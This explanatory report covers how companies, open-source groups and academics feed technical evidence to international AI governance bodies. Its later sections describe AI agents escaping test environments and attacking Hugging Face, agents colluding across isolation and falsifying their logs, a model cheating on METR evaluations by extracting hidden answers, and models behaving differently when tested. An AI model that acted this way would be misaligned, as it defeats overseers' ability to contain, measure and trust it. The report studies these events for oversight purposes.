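# How companies, open-source communities and academic networks supply technical input to international AI governance

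## The three sources of technical input and the bodies that use it

International AI governance is the work of assessing artificial intelligence and setting rules for it across national borders. Scientific panels, government testing institutes, standards committees and regulators all take part. They all depend on technical input, meaning the data, test results, methods, draft text or operating experience that outsiders give them. For example, a committee writing a standard for testing AI models needs people with testing experience, many of whom work for companies or universities.

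Three groups supply most of this input. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The open-source community is a looser collection of volunteers, maintainers, foundations and firms that build AI software or models in public, under licences that permit reuse. Academic networks are researchers from several institutions or countries who work together on assessments, research agendas or public statements. The groups overlap considerably. Google sells access to closed models and also releases the open Gemma series, and professors consult for companies. The groups differ more clearly in what they can observe.

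### What each source can observe

A frontier developer's staff choose a model's training data, test intermediate versions that nobody outside will ever use, and can study how customers use the finished product. They also hold many of the records that an investigator would need after an accident. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, states that private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 and often make the decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities. A government that wants to know whether a dangerous ability appeared before or after the last stage of training can usually ask only the company that sells the model.

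Some models have open weights, which means that anyone can download their trained parameters. Users can then train the model further (fine-tuning), connect it to other software and run it on a private machine. Its developer cannot see this work or step in if someone misuses the model. People in the open-source community do this work daily, so they can observe which safeguards still work after fine-tuning, what breaks when a hospital or a farm service builds the model into its own system, and how well the model works in a language that its developer barely tested.

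How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on what its developer released. With only the weights, they can adapt the model and describe its behaviour, but they cannot reproduce it or trace its behaviour to the training data. Some projects also publish data and code, and a few, such as the BigScience consortium that built the BLOOM model in 2022, have worked collaboratively from the start. The panel rates outsiders' control as medium for open weights, medium to high where a developer also publishes components such as training data, and highest where the whole development process is open. The community's knowledge is also scattered, and no central body can answer questions on its behalf.

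Academics seldom see inside a company, but they can compare systems or countries, repeat other people's experiments and publish their methods with their results. Companies have little reason to publish comparisons that favour a rival's model. A recent example of work by an academic network is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* compares 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for data governance, supply-chain security and the open-source ecosystem, which form a single indicator.

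The comparison also shows the limits of academic evidence. The group used only public information, so a country with good but unpublished arrangements would probably score too low. Its contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, so a report led by academics is not necessarily independent of companies. Academic tests can also become unreliable once they are published, because the questions and answers may end up in a model's training data and the model may memorise them. Some of the more promising methods for detecting dishonesty in a model use its internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works. Outsiders can apply these methods freely to open-weight models but need the developer's permission to apply them to closed models.

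### The bodies that receive it

No single organisation collects all this input. In August 2025, the General Assembly created two of the bodies that receive it, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, by a resolution adopted without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel summarises existing research once a year and does not prescribe policy or cover military uses. The Dialogue brings governments and other interested parties together for up to two days a year. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), describes the Dialogue as a political track and the panel as its scientific backbone. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 and has since started on shorter thematic briefs. The second Dialogue will meet in New York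 on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a UN review that September.

The International AI Safety Report is separate from the UN panel and predates it. The UK announced the report at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it, according to the UK government's notice on the report. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel.

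Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Nine countries and the European Union linked theirs in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The network completed its first guidance document in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul that industry leaders and civil society organisations also attended. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's institute, AISI, summarises the guidance. It covers topics such as choosing a benchmark and drawing out a model's full abilities, and it addresses outside evaluators,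 which test models they did not build.

The table sets these bodies beside three others that draw heavily on the same suppliers.

| Body | Mandate | Output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military domain | Annual report and thematic briefs | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Give governments and other parties a yearly forum on cooperation | Co-chairs' summary; agreed priorities due in the second cycle | None |
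| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the science of advanced AI safety | Periodic report, with editions in 2025 and 2026 | None |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Develop shared ways of testing advanced AI | Best-practice guidance | None; members keep their national powers |
| Hiroshima process (a G7 initiative; the OECD runs its reporting framework) | Encourage developers of advanced AI to follow a code of conduct and report on it | Companies' own reports, which the OECD publishes | Voluntary |
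| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of two international standards organisations | Write international standards for AI | Standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Supervise providers of general-purpose AI models (whoever places them on the EU market) | Guidance, information requests, model evaluations | Binding in the EU, with fines |

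Only the body in the last row can compel a company to answer. The others rely on what suppliers volunteer and what researchers have published. Two proposals may change that, but neither has yet given an international body the power to demand a test result. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee the most capable models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked member states to agree on a framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

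Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend having many bodies, arguing that overlapping forums can adapt quickly and that the failure of one does not stop the rest. The UN panel looked at much the same set of venues but found each one "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Neither group says much about the burden on those who supply the input. Each new forum adds meetings, and a volunteer maintainer or a small university team cannot staff all of them as a large company can. The overlapping bodies may therefore hear from the same few contributors several times.

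### Four roles for a supplier

A supplier's influence on the result depends more on what the body asks it to do than on how much it knows. A supplier has the least influence when it only answers questions. The UN panel, for example, may consult outside experts informally. The body decides what to ask, compares the answer with others and writes its own conclusions. The supplier can still mislead by leaving things out or choosing a favourable test, but it doesn't choose the question.

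Consultation gives suppliers more influence. When a body consults a supplier on a plan, the supplier can object to options, suggest topics and learn which way the officials are leaning, so it can influence the agenda as well as the facts. The choice of whom to invite therefore matters a great deal. In September 2026 the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI at which company chief executives spoke. In the IPS Journal article *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff complained that Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry, apart from member states, and that the meeting focused on the technologies and how to fix them while leaving out jobs and inequality. The choice of speakers may have contributed to that focus, and so did the Council's mandate, which is limited to peace and security, as the same article acknowledges.

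Shortly before the network started, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested limiting companies to roughly this level of involvement. It proposed letting them join particular working groups as non-voting observers, because fuller membership could cause real or perceived capture, in which regulated companies steer regulation towards their own interests.

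A supplier that drafts text also chooses the initial definitions, scope and defaults. Anyone who disagrees has to notice the problem, explain it and win support for a change. For example, if a draft defines an "incident" as an event that caused harm, the reporting system excludes near misses, and nobody will debate that omission unless a reader notices it.

NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, has brought together more than 280 organisations in an AI consortium. One of its task groups works on "zero drafts", preliminary standards that stakeholders help to write and that then go into the private-sector standards process. This drafting is hard for outsiders to follow. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, and it planned to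 admit new members with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis. That rule favours organisations with staff to spare. The EU used a more formal procedure to involve outside groups in drafting its code for general-purpose AI.

Self-regulation gives suppliers of technical input the most control, because they write the rules, apply them and judge their own compliance. Several frontier developers now hold back models that exceed risk thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie particular model capabilities to particular tests and safeguards. These thresholds constrain a company when it keeps to them, but companies set their own, and the UN panel found no standardised evaluation or external verification to support them. The agreement that US President Donald Trump and a group of technology executives signed in September 2026 also rests mainly on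 self-regulation.

A single company can hold all four roles in the same month with different bodies. None of these roles is improper in itself, and a rule drafted without help from anyone with operating experience may well be unworkable. But as the supplier takes on more of the work, the body has fewer chances to catch an error or a slanted choice.

### Why governments cannot simply do without interested parties

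Governments have to make rules for AI while knowing much less about it than the companies that develop it, a gap economists call information asymmetry. These companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded in the United Nations report that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, where rigorous independent assessment is standard.

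Hiring more experts would help, but most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the field, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The safety institutes have skilled staff, but much of their access to unreleased models comes from voluntary agreements. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to let an institute test a model if they know it will pass the results to other governments. An institute may therefore have to choose between learning more about models and sharing more with its partners. Countries without an institute then have to rely on what companies and better-placed governments decide to publish.

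The gap also widens over time. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI agent can complete on its own, defining length as the time a human expert would need. According to the UN panel, that length has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. At this rate it grows about sixfold between the panel's annual reports, so an assessment can be badly out of date before the next one appears. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because governments can either act on thin evidence now or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late.

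Even this measure of the pace comes from an organisation close to the industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves and then rests its own claims about capability on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", and they give the doubling time as an example. That figure is probably better described as developer-adjacent, since METR is not a developer but relies on developers for early access to some models. They are still right that the panel does not explain how it corrects for where its evidence comes from. Excluding developers' evidence would not solve the problem, because a company is often the only source of evidence on models it has trained but not released. Without it, the panel would have almost nothing to tell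 governments about those models.

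## Getting safety information from companies

A government or international body that wants to know what a company has learned about its own models can rely on voluntary sharing, ask the company to fill in a public questionnaire or, where a law allows, demand an answer. The companies' main joint channel for voluntary sharing is the Frontier Model Forum.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six members are American, so the Forum includes no Chinese or European developers, and xAI is not a member either. The Forum works mainly on severe risks to public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have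 a track record of safety and clearly intend to contribute.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* says that it is funded by members' fees and does not lobby. A board with one representative from each member oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. Most board members work on policy, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs. People who deal with governments on the companies' behalf therefore oversee the use of knowledge that comes in large part from technical staff. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, from 2023, the founders promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance no longer mentions one.

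The Forum's income was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which pays for a small organisation that has to draw on its members' experts. Its four workstreams cover biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from these workstreams. The five formal comments it listed all went to the US government.

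*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the Frontier Model Forum's newest product, a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December 2026, but it will review them in consultation with its members.

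The Forum also supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that its four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant paid for a virology benchmark that regulators and academics can now use. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. An organisation governed by AI companies therefore now funds the development of tests for AI companies' models. The research may still be good, but anyone who uses these tests should know who paid for them.

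### What the members share with each other

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. It covers three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from.
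- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about the attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to build a biological weapon, hacking or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak from a competitor may add it to its own tests, train its model to resist it or improve its monitoring. The company may not use what it learns about the competitor's model to build a better product. The list does not include passing the information to a government.

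These limits protect the companies too. A detailed account of a weakness can reveal valuable intellectual property, and competitors who exchange commercial information risk breaking antitrust law. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements so that members could speak candidly without either risk, but some uncertainty remains. Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share.

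The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of exchanges between its members went well. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 states that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Three months later, the Forum added that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Neither publication gives a count or cites an outside review, so outsiders cannot tell whether members warn each other every week or only a few times a year. A government could ask for three figures that would be of little use to an attacker: the number of warnings in each category, the number of members that sent one, and the usual delay between discovery and warning.

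The best-documented use of the channel is to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the outputs of American ones. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026 published in the Hindustan Times, reports that the three companies share information through the Forum for this purpose. OpenAI confirmed its part, and the others declined to comment. This kind of copying, which the companies call adversarial distillation, is a safety problem because the copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. US officials estimate that it also costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit a year. Because the companies have an obvious reason to cooperate against a shared commercial threat, their cooperation is weak evidence that any of them would tell its competitors about an embarrassing failure of its own.

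### What reaches governments

The Frontier Model Forum's founding mandate included channels to governments. Almost three years later, in May 2026, its information-sharing agreement covered only member companies. The Forum planned to bring in other frontier developers and was still exploring what it might share with governments.

Individual companies give governments information by letting them test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American safety institute within NIST, tests models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to this in May 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they renegotiated. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but the arrangement is fragile. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US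 government test AI models* reports that the agreements are voluntary and that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. The tests show officials what a model does under conditions the officials choose, but not necessarily what went wrong earlier in the company's own laboratory.

In his testimony, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on working relationships is quicker. He is probably right about the speed, but his advice also suits the Forum's members, who entered the existing channels voluntarily. The government channels he described lead only to the US government, and the Forum's updates mention no channel to the UN panel or any other international body. The companies' next planned institution is unlikely to help. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, but without government oversight,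 according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" for several activities. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates it from incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which participants both give and receive information. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred, usually required by law or by an order. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an event and recovering from it.

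A hypothetical near miss shows how they differ. A company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a closed network. The agent finds a badly configured server, reaches the internet through it and tries to log in to a university's computer, but fails. After 20 minutes an alarm goes off and an engineer stops the test. Nobody outside the company is harmed.

The security team immediately closes the connection, saves the logs, looks for the same fault in other tests and warns the university. It has to do most of this before anyone knows exactly what happened. In a more serious case, the company might also bring in outside investigators or a government agency.

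A few days later, the company can tell the other Forum members how the agent got out, since model autonomy is one of the capabilities of concern. Those members can then check their own test networks. They may use the warning to repair a fault or design a better test, but not to tell customers that a competitor lost control of its agent.

Whether an authority learns about the escape depends on how the law defines an incident. The company has to report it by the deadline if the definition covers any attempt to enter an outside system without permission, but not if it covers only harmful events. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than formal reporting does. But the Forum's voluntary channel does not reach governments, so six companies could know about the escape while no regulator did. If similar escapes happened at four companies in a month, the authorities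 might miss the pattern.

### Who should define an incident

The Forum also recommends that companies required to report incidents help define them. This makes practical sense because an agent may contact thousands of outside computers in a day, and the company's engineers know which of those contacts their logs can identify as unauthorised. A definition written without their help could lead to many useless reports. Companies could also interpret it differently, which would make their figures impossible to compare.

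But companies also have an interest in a narrow definition, because each report can lead to questions, bad publicity or a fine. Near misses are especially easy to leave out because often only the company knows about them. An authority can deal with this by asking companies whether they can detect and count a type of event, then deciding for itself whether the event is important enough to report. It should also try each draft definition on past cases. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. A definition that excluded this event because it happened during a test would be too narrow.

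The Forum's advice that sharing should not trigger a duty to report also has some merit. If warning a competitor could start a legal deadline, the company's lawyers would probably delay the warning or remove the useful details, leaving other companies exposed for longer. But companies could come to treat anything they have shared through the Forum as exempt from reporting. The law can prevent both problems by making the duty depend only on the event. If the agent in the example had entered the university's computer and the law covered such break-ins, the company would have to report the break-in whether or not it had warned anyone else.

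That still leaves near misses below the reporting threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and considers how reporting differs when a regulator runs the system and when another agency does. In US aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise pilots, generally may not use those reports against them. A similar arrangement for AI would give governments early warnings without requiring companies to hand evidence to the agency that could fine them.

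### How much to publish about biological tests

Some test results are dangerous to publish, whatever the company's motives. A full account of how a model helped someone work with a virus could show others how to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from such tests by who should receive it.

| Recipients | Information |
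|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted experts, including government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models (accounts of how an attack could happen), detailed methods and interpretation, ways in which testers enhanced the model |
| Parties responsible for reducing the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, training data, private test data |

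These general rules can change depending on the results. For example, a company would normally name the model it tested, but not if that drew attention to an unreleased model with a serious weakness. It can share details of a weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem or after a set period, such as 12 months.

Experts disagreed about how much companies should reveal about enhancements, such as further training or extra tools, that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities. Many wanted companies to publish these details, but too few agreed for the Forum to recommend it. The Forum suggested that companies might instead publish a rough measure of effort, such as the hours testers spent. Even this would help readers considerably, because a model that fails a test after an afternoon's work might pass after a month's.

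Some experts also wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model does cross a danger threshold, however, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the public can see less evidence for alarming results than for reassuring ones. An organisation that relies on published research, as the UN panel largely does, should take this into account. It could ask for a few of its experts to join the trusted group, or ask a safety institute that has seen the details whether they support the published conclusion.

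### The OECD's Hiroshima reports

Under the more public Hiroshima framework, organisations describe how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* lists 39 questions in seven sections for the first version, launched in February 2025. Some cover incidents, such as whether an organisation documents the steps it takes after an incident and how it shares information about incidents with others. They do not cover which incidents have occurred, so the company in the invented example could answer every question truthfully without mentioning its agent's escape.

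Organisations took about three to four hours to fill in the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and had to leave out confidential information. The OECD checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether the answers are true. It can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information, but someone else would usually have to find the inaccuracy first. Leading AI developers also informed the framework's design, according to Business at OECD's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025).

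Version 2.0 followed in May 2026. It has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI, and it is easier for small firms to complete. More than 50 organisations promised to use it, according to the OECD (2026), and reports that arrived by 1 September will feed into the next analytical review. By 30 November the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026.

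Many of the reports come from organisations that do not train frontier models, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how much the framework reveals about those models. One is from RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and a Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. Among the Forum's members, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also reported in both years. Google took part in the first round, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. Amazon reported in October 2025 and promised to use the new version, but had no 2026 report on the list by the end of November. Meta had no report on it from either year. The reports are most useful as a starting point for questions. If a company states that outside experts test its models, for example, an official can ask who the experts are and what they found.

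### The EU's information requests

The European Commission has powers that the OECD lacks. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for testing and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. In the year before these powers took effect, providers had to follow the rules but the Commission could not enforce them, and the AI Office held technical discussions with providers.

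The European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which seems to be wrong because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients and treated the requests as a preliminary step before possible investigations.

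It is not entirely clear how binding these first letters were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, and the AI Act lets the Commission require documents from providers of general-purpose models. But the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the parallel rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but can be fined for a misleading answer. Anyone using the replies as evidence would need to know which rules applied, because a company that answers voluntarily may be freer to leave things out.

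In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems. It sent further questions on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Even under a legal order, a company cannot hand over records it never made, so regulators also need to ask how it monitors its agents and how quickly it would notice an escape.

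The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies. Any case would probably involve a dispute over what the Act covers. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Even on that reading, the rules might not cover a failed attempt to log in to a university's computer.

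## Checking what companies report

A company can answer every question on time and still be wrong about its own models or leave out an important result. Someone outside the company has to see the evidence behind its answers, whether it gave them voluntarily or under a legal order. How much that person can confirm depends mainly on how much access they have.

### What an evaluator can confirm

Outside evaluators work with roughly five levels of access.

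| Access | Claims an evaluator can confirm | Claims an evaluator cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the company promised, and whether its documents agree with each other | Whether the tests took place as described and the results are accurate |
| Ordinary use of the model | How the released product behaves, and whether its safeguards resist common tricks | What the model can do without safeguards, and how unreleased versions behave |
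| Privileged access before release | Which dangerous abilities the model has, and how well its safeguards hold up, before the public can use it | What happened during training or internal use |
| Internal records | Whether the published account matches the company's own documents and data | Events that nobody recorded, or records that the company held back |
| Staff inside the company | Whether employees follow the published policy in their daily work | Anything outside the agreed scope |

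Until recently, evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking work as an evaluator inside AI companies. But the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 supports the conclusion, since the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and a test before release would have missed it.

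Internal records can help outside evaluators check some of what a company reports. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. An evaluator with this material can notice when a published claim contradicts an internal memo. But the company usually picks the documents, and an interview shows only what an employee believes. For important claims, the evaluator should ask for the underlying logs or test data.

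### How safety institutes test models

Safety institutes mostly get privileged access to models before release, under voluntary agreements like those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Their staff usually connect to the model remotely and run their own tests.

Test results depend on which safeguards are on. To measure a model's underlying ability, testers use a version with fewer safeguards. According to OpenAI, AISI did this when it tested OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with the filters for hacking requests switched off. To measure the safeguards, testers leave them on and try to get round them. Two institutes could therefore both be right if one reports that a model is good at hacking and the other reports that it refuses to help hackers.

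The institute tells the company what it found so the company can fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes' work with concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems. It also lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. An international body could use this list to decide whether a test report is complete enough to rely on.

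Sharing results among institutes is harder. Adan and colleagues expected institutes to withhold details that could help a rival build more powerful systems, such as a model's architecture or the best techniques for drawing out its abilities. They saw little risk in sharing testing standards and software.

A joint exercise led by Singapore's institute in 2025 avoided much of this difficulty by using two open-weight models. Eight countries and the EU tested the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. A language model and human reviewers both scored the answers.

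*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the strength of safeguards and the reliability of automated scoring varied by language and type of harm. It recommends translations that suit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers. A good score in English is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in Kiswahili, and translating the English test and having another model mark it may not provide enough evidence either. The tests could not show how closed or unreleased models would perform.

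### One model, three scores

Even a careful evaluator with good access can produce a misleading number. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while working towards an answer).

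METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it scored these attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
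|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A simplified example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take an expert 40 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator leaves out the four attempts that involved cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. The same attempts could therefore put the model's 50% time horizon below, above or at 40 hours.

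Excluding the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in a test rather than doing the work. METR's standard rule may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

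If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 30 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit under METR's standard scoring rule and above it under either alternative. A company that chose its own scoring rule could decide whether the law applied to it. A body that receives such a score should therefore ask for the scoring rule, the number of cheating attempts, the method of detecting them and the result under other reasonable rules. It should also ask for the exact instructions, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

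METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Its own measurement was very uncertain, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A citation that describes this conclusion as independent should mention that OpenAI supplied part of the evidence.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

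On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a small outside team each published a report on how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers what the agents did, how the safeguards failed and the steps to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An outsider would have struggled to discover this without the company's records.

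The outside team, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The team found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal its answers, and they went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The team also estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The examples it found were small and easy to spot, but they show that investigators cannot rely on an agent's logs without checking them.

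Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, and on 29 July the two sides agreed on a two-day visit and seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved.

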